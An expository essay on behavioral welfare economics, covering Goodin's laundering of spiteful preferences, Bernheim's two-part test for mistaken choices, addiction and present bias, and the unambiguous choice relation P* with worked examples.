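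The same reasoning applies to hatred. A voter who enjoys expressing contempt for a minority also gets that enjoyment whether or not her side wins, and she gives up just as little to get it. Goodin acknowledges that "principled malevolence" would not be filtered out, and that people may behave more fanatically as voters than in private. Voting may therefore do more to remove greed than hatred.

In *The Market and the Forum*, Elster (1986) agrees that nobody can defend a policy in public merely by saying that it is good for himself. But this shows only that speakers have to appeal to the common good, whether or not they care about it. To conclude that public debate improves their preferences, one must also assume that they come to believe what they keep saying. Elster adds that if they do so only to escape the discomfort of insincerity, their new preferences won't be autonomous. He also sees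 no way to rule out autonomous spite, a malicious desire not acquired through conformity, habit or some other irrelevant influence.

### Practical devices and who would use them

Officials would have to launder any preferences that voters don't launder themselves. Elster describes the worry that power-seekers would use any device for eliminating bad preferences for their own purposes, and so do more harm than the preferences would. He takes Goodin's reply to be that people can censor themselves. When bad preferences survive self-censorship, Goodin wants officials to be free enough to override mistaken demands, but he relies on elections to make them answer later to voters who, he hopes, will be grateful by then. Goodin also thinks his paternalism is mild, because officials would only disregard certain votes and demands, not force anyone to act against their will.

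His most specific proposal concerns legislative debate. The House of Commons forbids disrespectful use of the monarch's name, and members of Congress may not disparage a state or abuse one another. Goodin would extend this courtesy to citizens and groups of citizens, so that nobody could use racist arguments to defend a bill in the chamber. He knows that legislators could still pass the bill and boast about their racist motives outside. The rule would be little more than a polite fiction, but he thinks people's dignity depends largely on symbols and gestures.

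Ronald Dworkin had objected that a legislator who ignored his constituents' prejudices would lose his seat. Goodin replies that the legislator need only keep quiet about them, and that his votes can still reflect them perfectly. But then the rule no longer filters the decision. If the town's councillors voted as their constituents wished without mentioning the newcomers, the newcomers might be spared an insult. The totals would still include spite, though, so the councillors would still choose plan A and the two families would lose their homes.

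Courts sometimes come closer to a real input filter. Chang cites *Palmore v. Sidoti*, in which the US Supreme Court held in 1984 that a state could not deny a divorced mother custody of her child because of her interracial remarriage. The Court granted that private biases might be beyond the law's reach, but said that "the law cannot, directly or indirectly, give them effect." The ruling barred judges from counting those biases, but they could still deny such a mother custody for other reasons.

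### Smokers, drivers and officials

In the preceding chapter of his book, Goodin argues that choices are misleading indicators of preference and that we must always look at the reasons behind them. For example, people who evade the taxes that pay for roads and sewers may still want them. Each would like the others to pay, but all of them would prefer everyone paying, themselves included, to nobody paying. The evaders may have no false beliefs, but an observer who concludes that they don't want roads has misunderstood their options, because each was choosing only whether to add her own payment.

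Goodin's main example is the smoker who tries to quit. He reports that the World Health Organization defines addiction in terms of trying and failing to stop. If a smoker has tried and failed, Goodin takes the attempts as better evidence of the smoker's deeper preferences than the continued smoking. He thinks policymakers should rely on such evidence when they consider discouraging the next generation from starting. His argument depends only on what smokers have tried to do, not on the neuroscience of addiction.

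Failed attempts to quit reveal a conflict that a record of purchases would miss, but they don't show by themselves which preference is deeper. A man may try again and again to give up coffee because he falsely believes that it is damaging his heart, or to stop seeing a woman because his family is ashamed of her. His repeated attempts don't show that he would be better off if he succeeded. Goodin's advice to look at people's reasons therefore applies to attempts to quit as well as to purchases. The smoker has a good reason to quit if he wants to protect his health, because smoking does threaten it. His attempts are weak evidence about another smoker who has never wanted to quit.

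Goodin then considers who should judge a person's interests. He accepts that people are usually the best judges of their own, but treats this as an empirical generalization with exceptions. Weak-willed people persuade themselves that what they can't bring themselves to do wasn't in their interest anyway. People who face a risk tell themselves that it will never happen to them, and many neglect their own old age. Goodin says that public officials have no personal failure to explain away. They work with statistics showing that the harm will happen to someone, and they serve institutions that outlive individuals.

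An official could correct the first shopper's belief about the headache pills, but he could not learn from statistics about the pills whether a particular shopper likes the brand enough to make it the right purchase. With seat belts, a rough guess about tastes may be good enough, since most people find a belt only slightly uncomfortable. Goodin's case for officials is therefore strongest where differences in taste are unlikely to matter and people are badly wrong about the facts.

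Goodin's reliance on elections is less convincing. The voters who judge the official are often the people whose mistakes he is correcting, and a smoker who neglects his old age may oppose a tobacco tax for the same reason he smokes. Goodin can reply that people take a longer view when they vote. Still, a minister who faces an election in two years, or who depends on tobacco revenue, has a personal stake in the decision. Later gratitude wouldn't prove that an official had judged correctly, either. People may come to approve of a ban because they have stopped wanting what they can't have, like the fox in the fable Elster recalls, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour.

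An opponent of paternalism might object even to an official who was right. Grill (2015), in *Antipaternalism as a Filter on Reasons*, understands antipaternalism as a doctrine that keeps certain facts from being the reasons they would otherwise be. Someone who held this view could refuse to count an unwilling driver's safety as a reason to make him wear a seat belt. Goodin can't reply that laundering only disregards people's demands, because he also defends laws that require people to act in their own best interests.

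### Ignoring suspect preferences or discounting them

In *The Problem of Unauthorized Welfare*, Vallentyne (1991) finds Goodin's work on laundering preferences promising but argues that planners should discount suspect preferences rather than ignore them completely. In one of his examples, Robert has to choose music for himself and Maria. He enjoys disco and opera equally, and she enjoys only disco. He also takes malicious pleasure in making her listen to music she dislikes, and she has a meddlesome wish that he listen to opera.

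| | Robert's full welfare | Maria's full welfare | Robert's welfare without suspect sources | Maria's welfare without suspect sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disco | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Opera | 120 | 70 | 60 | 0 |

A utilitarian who ignores the malice and the meddling will choose disco, by 120 to 60. But both people would be better off with opera, Robert by 60 and Maria by 10.

Vallentyne's solution starts with the options that would be best if suspect welfare didn't count. He then rules out any option that would leave someone with less full welfare than she would have under every one of them. A utilitarian then chooses the remaining option with the highest total of full welfare. Here opera remains and has the higher total, 190 to 120. If Maria had no meddlesome wish, opera would give her 0 and disco 60. Vallentyne would then rule opera out, because otherwise Robert's malice would leave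 her worse off. He would also rule out the town's parking lot and bus depot if some newcomers would be worse off with them than with the park.

Vallentyne's rule avoids making everyone worse off just to launder preferences. Goodin might object that it still officially recognizes Robert's malice, which insults Maria even when she gains. Vallentyne would presumably answer that respecting people includes taking account of whatever matters to them, a justification he suggests but does not develop.

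Either approach requires a planner to work out what people's preferences would be without the malice. Vallentyne admits that the suspect parts of a preference may not separate neatly from the rest, and that there may be no fact about which cleaned-up version is correct. The table in the town example listed how much of each total came from spite, but a real resident who favors the bus depot may want a shorter walk to work and also resent the newcomers, and she may not know how much of her support comes from each.

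## How economists decide that a choice is a mistake

Harsanyi and Goodin both want to correct choices that rest on error, so they need a way to identify them. According to Bernheim, most economic studies define a mistake, openly or not, as a choice that goes against the person's true preferences. This definition is circular, because economists infer true preferences from the choices that are not mistakes.

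Suppose a woman sometimes buys branded headache pills and sometimes generic ones. One economist says her brand purchases are mistakes because she truly prefers the generic, and cites her generic purchases as proof. Another says the reverse and cites her brand purchases. Neither can refute the other without evidence that doesn't depend on already knowing what she prefers.

Bernheim looks for a solution in an example from Bernheim and Rangel's *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* (2004). American visitors to the United Kingdom know that traffic comes from the right, but they often look only to the left before stepping into the street, and some die as a result. Nobody supposes that they enjoy looking left or want to get hurt. Bernheim says he would pull such a man back, and he is willing to bet that the man would thank him rather than accuse him of suppressing his preferences.

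Almost everyone would call this a mistake, but it is hard to say why without assuming that the man wanted to cross safely, which is a claim about his preferences. Calling his choice stupid only expresses an opinion and gives us no rule for less obvious cases.

### The two-part test

Bernheim's solution is to look at how the person understood the situation. He calls a choice a mistake if it meets two conditions:

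1. **Characterization failure:** the person chose on a picture of the options and their outcomes that conflicts with the information available to her.
2. **A different choice without the failure:** the menu contained another option that she would choose over this one in a setting where she didn't have the faulty picture.

Suppose a person picks x from the menu X in frame d. Under a definition that doesn't use her true preferences, her choice is a mistake if she mischaracterizes the options in d and would pick another option y in X over x in some frame d′ where she characterizes them correctly.

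Norma, who takes the yellow box because she thinks it holds bananas, has looked inside both boxes before. The information was therefore available to her, and her picture of the boxes conflicts with it. To check the other condition, we let her look again. What she does next depends on her tastes:

| Norma's ranking of fruit | Her choice when confused | Her choice after looking again | Was the original choice a mistake? |
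|---|---|---|---|
| Bananas, apples, pears | Yellow (pears) | Red (apples) | Yes |
| Bananas, pears, apples | Yellow (pears) | Yellow (pears) | No |

She is equally confused in both rows, but in the second she makes the right choice for the wrong reason. A planner choosing for her should ignore her original choice in the first case and could safely copy it in the second. He can tell the cases apart by watching what she does after looking, without knowing her ranking. He only needs to know that she forgot about the pears and would have taken the red box if she had remembered, not that she expected bananas.

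A conflict between two choices does not by itself satisfy the test. Norman's lunch order changes with his hunger, but he always knows what a salad and a sandwich are. Neither order is a mistake unless someone can show that hunger or fullness gives him a false belief about the lunch he will get. He may have constructed a different ranking each time, as Bernheim thinks people do.

The requirement that a person would choose differently in some setting also rules out some theories. An economist might claim that another man, who never orders salad, really prefers it but always acts from habit. If he would not order salad in any setting, Bernheim sees no reason to believe that he would be better off with it.

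### What the test leaves alone

Economists can use the test to identify mistakes in a person's indirect judgments about means, but not in her direct judgments about ends. Norma can be wrong about which box to take. But if she knows what it is like to eat both apples and pears and prefers apples, an analyst who thinks she ought to prefer pears is only disagreeing with her about what makes a good life. Bernheim says no economic research has shown that anyone's direct judgments are mistaken, and that the supposed examples usually turn out to involve indirect ones.

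One might object that people don't want fruit for its own sake, either. They want the taste, or the feeling of having eaten, so even a choice between two open boxes is an indirect judgment. Bernheim accepts this possibility but replies that Norma has eaten apples, pears and bananas before and understands what each will do for her. Someone who had never tasted a pear would be less able to judge.

A critic could go further and argue that human reasoning is so defective that every indirect judgment is suspect. If so, no choice would be reliable evidence of well-being, and some form of paternalism would be unavoidable. Bernheim replies that behavioral economists have found problems only in limited areas of life. This is a reasonable answer for choices about lunch and fruit, but less reassuring for choices about a pension or a career, which people make too rarely to learn much from repetition.

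The test mostly avoids the circularity, but we still have to assume something about what people want, if only that Norma wants to answer honestly when we ask her what is in a box. That is a much safer assumption than that she prefers apples. We must also assume that looking inside the boxes corrects her memory without affecting her in other ways. If seeing ripe apples gave her a sudden craving, her second choice would reflect the craving as well as the correction.

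### Evidence that someone misunderstood

An economist can test whether people understand the ideas that a decision depends on. For example, a saver who doesn't understand compound interest may think that $100 invested at 5 percent a year simply earns $5 every year. She would expect to have $250 after thirty years, but she would really have about $432:

$100 × 1.05³⁰ ≈ $432

If an investor fails a test on compound interest, the economist has good reason to suspect that she mischaracterizes any investment whose value depends on it. Her choice may still be right, so the economist also has to find out what she would choose if someone told her the final amounts.

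Economists also look for evidence in how people notice, remember and predict things. Voters, for example, tend to favor the candidates at the top of a ballot. The economists Ariel Rubinstein and Yuval Salant model choices from ordered lists. Their conclusions about welfare depend on the model's account of how people choose, and Bernheim complains that they offer no evidence for that account. He suggests tracking people's eyes to see whether they skip the lower items, or paying them to recall the list accurately. If they skip or forget those items, they are in effect choosing from a shorter menu. An economist could then rely on their choices between pairs of options, provided the order makes no difference there.

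The most direct method is to ask factual questions whose answers we can check. Before Norma chooses, we could ask her what is in each box. But the question might make her stop and remember, and then we would not observe the choice she would have made without it.

What people say afterwards can also help, depending on what they say. Bernheim imagines two things Norma might say on finding the pears. She might say she wishes she had taken the red box because apples would have made her happier. Or she might say she thought the yellow box held bananas and would have taken the red one if she had remembered. Both statements express regret, but only the second is evidence of a mistake, because it links her choice to a false belief about the options.

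Regret alone does not show that a choice was a mistake, because people can regret choices they understood accurately when they made them. Norma may have known about the pears and wanted one, then changed her mind when she saw it. Calling her original choice a mistake would favor her later judgment over her earlier one for no good reason. Similarly, a man who insures his house for a year and has no fire may wish he had kept the premium, but he knew from the start that there would probably be no fire.

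The absence of regret also proves little. The shopper who underrates the generic headache pill may buy the brand-name one for years, pleased with how well it works, and never discover that the cheaper pill would have worked equally well.

Several kinds of evidence together give good reason to call the London pedestrian's step into the street a mistake, though any one of them might have another explanation. He might say "I thought it was safe to cross" or "I just wasn't thinking." We saw him look only to the left, and we know that people often cross streets out of habit. When he looks both ways, he waits for the traffic.

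### Addiction as a mistaken prediction

Bernheim and Rangel developed the idea of characterization failure while trying to explain addiction. In *Addiction, Cognition, and the Visceral Brain* (Bernheim and Rangel 2002), they proposed that sights and smells associated with a drug change how the brain represents a decision but not the addict's preferences. *Addiction and Cue-Conditioned Cognitive Processes* (Bernheim and Rangel 2002) introduced the term "characterization failure" for cases in which a person overlooks an option or a consequence, and so may not choose what he would most prefer if he had considered everything. In both papers, a mistake is still a gap between what people do and what they prefer, a definition Bernheim later criticized as circular.

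They wanted to explain puzzling behavior by addicts. In 2000, 70 percent of American smokers said they wanted to quit completely, and 41 percent stopped for at least a day to try to quit, but only 4.7 percent stayed off cigarettes for more than three months. Addicts often relapse long after withdrawal has ended, especially when they return to places where they used the drug. Some check into locked clinics or take disulfiram, a medicine that makes them ill if they drink. A person who always chose what he wanted would have no reason to restrict his own choices in this way.

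Bernheim and Rangel (2005), in *From neuroscience to public policy*, explain this behavior by a fault in how the brain predicts pleasure. They describe a fast, simple process that learns which actions bring pleasure soon afterwards, and identify it with a network of neurons that release dopamine. Much of the evidence comes from experiments in which monkeys received a signal and then, a few seconds later, a reward. At first the neurons fired when the reward arrived. After many repetitions they fired at the signal instead, and more strongly for larger rewards. When experimenters increased the reward, the neurons fired at the signal as before and then again at the reward, in proportion to how much it exceeded what the monkey had expected. With more repetitions, the response at the signal grew and the response at the reward disappeared again. Bernheim and Rangel take the response at the signal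 to be a forecast that improves with experience.

Most addictive drugs trigger dopamine directly, regardless of how much pleasure they give. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose that a pastry and a drug each give 10 units of pleasure. The forecast for the pastry rises until it reaches 10 and then stops, because the pastry is then no better than predicted. If the drug's direct effect acts like 15 extra units of reward, the forecast for the drug keeps rising until it reaches 25, although the user still gets only 10 units of pleasure. He therefore feels a strong urge to take the drug whenever something reminds him of it, and experience doesn't correct the error.

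The argument requires the brain to have separate processes for wanting and liking. Bernheim and Rangel cite the neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, who defend this view. In experiments on rats, researchers used the animals' facial expressions to judge how much they liked a taste. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats want more but not like it more. In other studies, people who took amphetamine or nicotine with a drug that blocks dopamine reported as much pleasure as before.

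Bernheim and Rangel conclude that only some drug use is a mistake. People can override the urge by thinking about the consequences, and some users plan ahead so well that they cut down when they expect prices to rise. The abstract of the 2004 article calls use among addicts "frequently" a mistake, while the 2005 paper says "sometimes," but an economist can't tell from either word whether a particular cigarette was a mistake.

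In *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (Bernheim 2008), Bernheim reported that he and Rangel had come to prefer interpreting this work within a framework that defines welfare by people's choices rather than by unobserved well-being. In his later account of the two-part test, he uses the dopamine research as evidence that choices made near drug cues involve characterization failure.

Such choices could plausibly meet the requirement of a different choice, because many addicts choose abstinence when nothing is reminding them of the drug. Characterization failure is harder to establish. Bernheim and Rangel quote a description of a man who rushed out to find heroin while knowing that this was disastrous for him. Unlike Norma, he could have answered every factual question correctly. The exaggerated forecast came from a process in his brain that he could not correct by thinking about it.

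To count his choice as a mistake, we have to extend characterization failure from a person's beliefs to the forecasts made by part of the brain. This seems justified for drugs, because researchers have some independent evidence of how much pleasure the drug gives, which they can compare with the forecast. Without such evidence, an economist could explain any choice they disliked by inventing a hidden forecast.

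### What brain data can show

In *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics*, Zhu (2026) gives four conditions for using brain data to judge welfare. The measurement must reliably track some quantity in a model of how people decide, such as a prediction of reward. The researcher must be able to tell that model apart from others with different implications for welfare, or admit that she can't. She must say what she takes welfare to be and defend that view. Anyone who uses the results for policy must deal with differences between people and with privacy and fairness.

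When researchers meet these conditions, brain data can help them decide between models that predict the same choices but different brain activity. Measurements can also show when a cue is affecting someone, which that person may not recall accurately an hour later. But Zhu argues that no measurement can establish which of a person's choices count toward her welfare. Governments can also act without such data. Zhu notes that the case for the United Kingdom's Tobacco and Vapes Act 2026 involved no brain measurements.

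Zhu models addiction by giving a person a long-run utility and a short-run utility. A cue temporarily gives the short-run utility more weight. Zhu cites Bernheim and Rangel's 2004 article for this effect of cues, but in their 2005 paper they explicitly reject the idea of two selves with different preferences. They treat the dopamine system and conscious reasoning as two ways of predicting the same experiences.

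The difference affects what the dopamine evidence can prove. If a cue causes a false prediction, we can compare the prediction with the experience and find that it was too high. But if it instead shifts control from one set of preferences to another, no such comparison is possible, and someone has to argue on other grounds that the long-run preferences should count. Bernheim himself wrote in 2008 that brain evidence may isolate the systems that motivate people, but he did not see how it could show which of them are preferences.

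### Misused information and missing facts

Bernheim's test concerns whether a person's choice conflicts with the information she has. Harsanyi's definition of true preferences also corrects for facts that she never had. The two often give the same result. Norma's choice of box is a mistake under both, and so is the choice of a shopper who buys the smaller pack of pills because she hasn't worked out the price per pill. But if someone reasons well from bad information, her choice can be a mistake under Harsanyi's definition and not under Bernheim's test.

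Suppose three women buy a branded headache pill. The generic works just as often, and the first two women would buy it if they knew that.

| Why she buys the brand | Bernheim's test, read strictly | Harsanyi's true preferences |
|---|---|---|
| She read that the two pills work equally well but remembers it wrongly | Mistake | Generic |
| A pharmacist she had good reason to trust told her that the generic works less often | Not a mistake | Generic |
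| She knows the facts and likes the brand enough to pay for it | Not a mistake | Brand |

The woman who trusted the pharmacist has a reasonable but false belief about the pills. It fits all the information available to her, so she does not suffer from characterization failure as Bernheim defines it. But her belief costs her $2, the same amount that misremembering costs the other woman. If we set aside only the choices that fail Bernheim's test, we must still treat her purchase as evidence that the brand is better for her.

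A visitor to London who doesn't know that the British drive on the left looks left, sees an empty road and steps out in front of a bus. On a strict definition, which counts a choice as a mistake only if the person used his information badly, he hasn't made one. But a bystander has just as much reason to pull him back as to pull back a visitor who knew and forgot. Where the false belief came from matters when we assess his reasoning, but much less when we ask what his choice reveals about what is good for him.

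Bernheim's limit has an advantage when nobody knows the facts. In one of his examples, Norma has just taken her first test in a physics course. She is willing to pay $60 for a security that pays $100 if she has passed and nothing if she hasn't. We don't know the true probability that she passed, so we can't compare her belief with it to tell whether she is underconfident. Her price doesn't reveal her belief either, since she might value money more if she passes and wants to celebrate, or if she fails and needs consoling.

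We can, however, check her memory. She says that she has passed 70 percent of her science tests over the past three years, but she has actually passed 90 percent. Once we remind her, she is willing to pay $80. If further questions reveal no other information that she has misused, Bernheim would rely on the $80 and set aside the $60. If she had turned down the security at a price of $70, her mistake would have cost her $80 − $70 = $10.

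An observer applying Harsanyi's later definition would have to estimate the probability that Norma passed herself, and her estimate might be wrong. But Bernheim's economist needs only Norma's test record.

Bernheim doesn't always keep to this limit. He describes a man who knows little about personal finance and would save nothing for retirement if left alone. Advertisements showing happy retirees on cruise ships would lead him to save 10 percent of his income. After a neutral adviser explained the consequences, he would save 8 percent, and he would choose 10 percent over nothing if those were the only options. Bernheim concludes that the man is better off with the advertisements than left alone, because only the choices he makes after seeing the adviser are free of characterization failure. But the adviser gave the man new knowledge rather than just helping him use what he already knew.

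If "available" information includes everything a person could have found out, it covers the side of the road the British drive on, which the man could have looked up. It also covers the evidence on generic pills, which the shopper could have looked up instead of trusting her pharmacist. Bernheim's test then comes close to Harsanyi's, and an observer has to decide what the facts are. That may be acceptable when the facts are well established, as they are in the driving example. The narrower test is safer where the observer's opinion may be no better than the chooser's.

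The two also differ over emotion. Harsanyi's original definition includes a clause about state of mind, so it might set aside the wishes of the man who smashes his phone in a rage. Bernheim's test counts his choice as a mistake only if the rage made him misjudge what would happen. If he understood that he would have no phone and still wanted to smash it at that moment, his choice was not a mistake in Bernheim's sense, even if he regretted it within the hour.

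### Is present bias a mistake?

People often plan to be patient and then aren't. Economists commonly represent this with a formula in which a person choosing today maximizes

u(today) + β × [δ × u(tomorrow) + δ² × u(the day after) + …]

Here u is her enjoyment on a given day. The number δ discounts each further day of delay by the same proportion, and β, which is less than 1, reduces the weight of everything after today.

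Suppose δ = 1 and β = 0.5. A woman can have a treat worth 3 units of enjoyment on Tuesday or a better one worth 4 on Thursday. On Monday both are in the future, so she compares 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 with 0.5 × 4 = 2 and plans to wait for Thursday. On Tuesday, that day's treat gets full weight, so she compares 3 with 0.5 × 4 = 2 and takes Tuesday's treat.

Many economists regard her choice on Tuesday as the error, as the name "present bias" suggests. They judge her welfare by the long-run criterion, which leaves out β and compares 3 with 4. This is attractive because on every day before Tuesday she would choose the Thursday treat, and she might even pay to commit herself to it. Bernheim reports that defenders of the criterion also ask him whether he rejects the medical consensus that addiction is a problem.

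He doesn't reject it, but he thinks the case of addiction is special because there is evidence of how drugs disrupt decisions. That evidence doesn't show that everyone who takes the earlier treat has the same trouble. In 2008 he listed five accounts of behavior that fits the formula. They predict exactly the same choices, so no record of what people choose can distinguish them, but they have different implications for welfare:

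| Account of the same behavior | What follows for the Tuesday treat |
|---|---|
| The woman truly discounts only by δ, and an irrational attraction to the present distorts her choices | Taking it on Tuesday is the error |
| She truly discounts by β × δ for every day of delay, and irrational anxiety about the distant future distorts her choices | Planning on Monday to wait is the error |
| A patient "planner" and a short-sighted "doer" bargain inside her each day | It depends on how much each of them should count |
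| She consists of many selves, one for each point at which she might have to decide | It depends on how we combine the interests of these selves |
| She has one set of preferences, which includes a concern with the temptations on her menu | Neither choice need be an error |

In the account that attributes her mistake to anxiety, a treat's true value halves with each day of delay. On Monday, the Tuesday treat is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and the Thursday treat only 0.125 × 4 = 0.5. She should plan to take the treat on Tuesday, but anxiety makes her give Thursday a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.125.

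Bernheim takes this possibility seriously. He says that many cultures encourage people to live in the moment, and that people near death tend to regret having worked too much. He suspects that economists who favor the long-run criterion may be successful workaholics who want everyone else to be like them. By his own argument, regret at the end of life can't prove that the earlier choices were mistakes, but it does make it harder to assume that the patient point of view is always correct.

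A critic might reply that people often complain about their own impatience. Norma might drink wine at a party and say she wishes she could get herself to stop drinking so much. Bernheim takes her to mean that she would choose soda if she could commit herself in advance. If so, the choice she would make beforehand conflicts with the one she makes at the party, but her complaint doesn't show that she misunderstood anything when she chose the wine.

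The same is true of the woman with the treats, who knows what she can have and when. She may still be wrong about herself. Suppose that on Monday she refuses a chance to commit to waiting until Thursday because she is sure that she will wait, although she has given in every Tuesday for a year. Her refusal could count as a mistake under Bernheim's test because her prediction conflicts with information she has, but taking the treat on Tuesday still would not. An economist who follows Bernheim must therefore keep both her plan to wait and her decision not to wait as evidence of what is good for her, although her ranking of the two treats reverses between them.

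## Judging welfare when the remaining choices conflict

After an economist sets aside every choice that fails Bernheim's test, the remaining choices may still conflict. Norman's two lunch orders do, as do the decisions of the woman who plans to wait for the better treat and then doesn't. To rank all of each person's options, the economist would have to discard one of the two conflicting choices without evidence against it. Bernheim and Rangel keep both choices and rank one option above another only when no remaining choice contradicts that ranking.

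### The unambiguous choice relation

Bernheim and Rangel start from the choice mapping C(X, f), which lists what a person is willing to choose from the menu X in the frame f. The choices that remain after the economist has removed the mistakes are the welfare-relevant domain. The unambiguous choice relation, P\*, is then defined as follows:

x P\* y if and only if the domain contains no choice from any menu X, in any frame f, in which x is available and she chooses y.

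x is better for a person than y if she never chooses y when she could have x. She doesn't have to choose x every time, because she may like a third option better than both.

In one of Bernheim's examples, Norma always chooses an apple when she can have one, and chooses an orange only when there is nothing else. Her choice between a pear and a banana depends on the frame. P\* ranks the apple first and the orange last but doesn't rank the pear against the banana. A policy that replaced her orange with any other fruit would make her better off. If it replaced her pear with a banana, an economist using P\* could not say whether she had gained or lost. If her choices never conflicted, P\* would be the same as the ordinary revealed preference ranking.

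Bernheim argues that no other ranking will do. He asks three things of a welfare ranking W:

1. W has no cycles.
2. If she never chooses y when x is available, W ranks x above y.
3. If she chooses y from a menu, and the choice is in the domain, W ranks nothing else on that menu above y.

Only P\* meets all three requirements. The second requires W to include every ranking in P\*. The third prevents W from including any others, because W would then rank some x above a y that she chose when x was available. That would imply that a choice the economist has already decided to respect was a mistake.

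The third requirement is the most questionable. Bernheim defends it by saying that any evidence good enough to show a choice is a mistake should already have led the economist to remove it. But evidence of a mistake is often partial. If an economist thinks a choice is probably a mistake but can't show it, she must either remove it completely or let it block a ranking just as any other choice would.

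In many applications, P\* requires agreement across all frames. Suppose that every menu can occur in every frame, and that within any one frame the person chooses as if she were maximizing a utility function. Then x P\* y holds exactly when she prefers x to y in every frame. A contrary preference in a frame she meets once a year is enough to rule out x P\* y, just as it would be in a frame she meets every day. Other economists have proposed using frequencies to settle such conflicts. For example, Jose Apesteguia and Miguel Ballester look for the complete ranking that comes closest to the observed choices. This method always produces an answer, but if a person makes the same mistake on most occasions, the answer will probably contain it.

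### Why P\* has no cycles

A ranking with a cycle would be useless for policy. If an apple were better than a pear, a pear better than a banana, and a banana better than an apple, another fruit would be better for Norma whichever one a planner gave her.

To see why this can't happen with P\*, suppose that it did contain a cycle:

x₁ P\* x₂, x₂ P\* x₃, …, xₙ P\* x₁

The person chooses some option xₖ from the menu {x₁, x₂, …, xₙ}, which contains every member of the cycle. The option just before xₖ in the cycle (xₙ if xₖ is x₁) is also on the menu. That option is better than xₖ according to P\*, which means that she never chooses xₖ when that option is available. This contradicts her choice of xₖ, so there can be no cycle.

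The proof assumes that the person chooses something from the menu and that the domain includes a choice from that menu in at least one frame. It doesn't assume that her choices are consistent or that she has underlying preferences. If there are no cycles, every finite menu contains at least one option that nothing else on the menu beats.

P\* can still leave two options unranked where an ordinary ranking would order them. Suppose Norma always takes an apple over a pear and a pear over a banana, and takes the apple when all three are available. But when offered only an apple and a banana, she sometimes takes the banana. P\* then ranks the apple above the pear and the pear above the banana, but does not rank the apple against the banana.

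Removing too many choices can make the assumption about menus fail. For example, an economist might keep only choices between two candidates because the order of names affects choices from longer ballots. Suppose a voter picks Adams over Baker, Baker over Clark, and Clark over Adams. If the economist has removed all her choices from the ballot listing all three, P\* can contain this cycle, and then no candidate is best for her.

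### Bounds on what something is worth

When a person's choices vary with the frame, P\* gives a range for the value of a good instead of a single number. Bernheim mentions someone who values an object at between $3 and $5, depending on the frame. Suppose the object is a glass bowl in a secondhand store. A shopper will pay at most $3 for it when it stands in a row of cheap bowls and at most $4 when it stands alone. She will pay up to $5 when a large label makes her think it is crystal, although the small print says it is glass.

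At any price below $3 she buys the bowl in every frame, so P\* ranks buying it above leaving it. At any price above $5 she never buys it, and the ranking is reversed. Between $3 and $5 she buys it in some frames and not in others, so P\* gives no ranking. The bowl is worth at least $3 to her and at most $5. If v(f) is the most that she will pay in frame f, then

lower bound = the smallest v(f) in the domain
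upper bound = the largest v(f) in the domain

Now suppose that she tells us she thought the bowl was crystal. Her purchases under that label fail Bernheim's test, so we remove them, and the upper bound falls to $4. How much a deletion narrows the range depends on which frame it removes:

| Frames that count | What the bowl is worth to her |
|---|---|
| All three | $3 to $5 |
| Without the crystal label | $3 to $4 |
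| Without the row of cheap bowls | $4 to $5 |
| Without the bowl standing alone | $3 to $5 |
| Only the bowl standing alone | $4 |

Removing the $4 frame doesn't change the bounds, because only the highest and lowest prices set them. An economist who wants narrower bounds should therefore look first for evidence about the frames that produce those two prices.

The same method applies to policies. A program that gives her the bowl is worth its cost at $2 but not at $6. At $4.50, it is not worth its cost if her purchases under the crystal label are excluded. If they are counted, her choices conflict, and nobody can say whether the program is worth the money.

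### Why the correcting happens in the deletions

Removing choices can only add rankings to P\*. P\* ranks x above y when no choice in the domain has her taking y with x available. If the full domain contains no such choice, no subset of it does either, so every existing ranking survives. A new ranking can appear when the deletion removes the choices that ruled it out.

An economist can remove too many choices. If she removes every choice in which both x and y were available, it is trivially true of the remaining choices that the person never chose y over x or x over y. P\* then ranks each above the other, forming a two-member cycle, and we can't use it to judge which is better for the person.

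The same reasoning shows why P\* never corrects an error by itself. If she chose y from a menu, and that choice is in the domain, P\* can't rank anything else on the menu above y. So when the domain includes all her choices, P\* can't be used to show that any of them was a mistake. In the abstract of their 2009 article, Bernheim and Rangel describe this as a virtue, calling P\* the most discerning criterion "that never overrules choice."

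If the first headache shopper always buys the brand, P\* ranks it above the generic. If a pharmacist then tells her the truth and she buys the generic, P\* no longer ranks the two pills, because her choices conflict. P\* ranks the generic higher only after the economist removes the earlier purchases.

How good the answer is therefore depends on the test for removing choices. Bernheim's test, read strictly, keeps the purchases of the woman whose pharmacist misinformed her, so P\* ranks the brand above the generic for her too.

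### When someone never notices the better option

A more serious problem arises when a person's choices agree with one another but rest on the same oversight every time. Suppose a man likes soup better than pizza, but whenever his cafeteria serves both, the smell draws him to the pizza counter and he takes pizza without noticing the soup. Since he never chooses soup when pizza is available, P\* ranks pizza above soup, and a planner who followed it would give him pizza even though he prefers soup.

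P\* gives a definite but wrong answer here, and his choices contain no conflict that would help the economist notice the error. Freer and Nosratabadi (2023), in *Revealed Preference Analysis Under Limited Attention*, credit Yusufcan Masatlioglu, Daisuke Nakajima and Erkut Ozbay with pointing out that P\* can differ from the preferences inferred from a model of attention.

Bernheim can reply that the economist should have removed these choices, because overlooking the soup is a characterization failure. She could check for this failure by tracking the man's eyes or testing his memory, as with voters and ballots. She could then have the server read out all the dishes and see what he orders. If he orders soup, and she has removed the lunches at which he overlooked it, P\* ranks soup above pizza.

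This answers the objection when someone has such evidence. But an economist who has only the cafeteria's receipts wouldn't know she needed it, because the receipts would look the same if the man simply loved pizza.

Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay try to infer what people notice from their choices. Their method has the opposite weakness, because someone who chooses consistently might have noticed only what she took, in which case her choices reveal no preferences. When Freer and Nosratabadi applied the model to experimental data, they could not recover any preferences for 63 percent of the subjects. They recovered some for every subject once they assumed that each person notices at least two options whenever the menu has that many. That assumption is false of the man in the cafeteria when the only dishes are pizza and soup, even though it seems mild.

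Rubinstein and Salant, and separately Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti, have argued that P\* may offer little guidance about welfare because it drops every conflicting comparison. They would model how a person's preferences and errors together produce her choices, and use the model to decide which preference underlies conflicting choices.

Bernheim replies that such a model is only as reliable as the evidence for it, and that economists seldom have enough evidence. If the choices conflict and nobody knows why, he thinks it more honest to report a range of answers than to eliminate the range by assumption. An economist who wants a narrower range can look for evidence that some of the choices are mistakes, or calculate the answer under several views of which choices count and check whether the results differ enough to matter.

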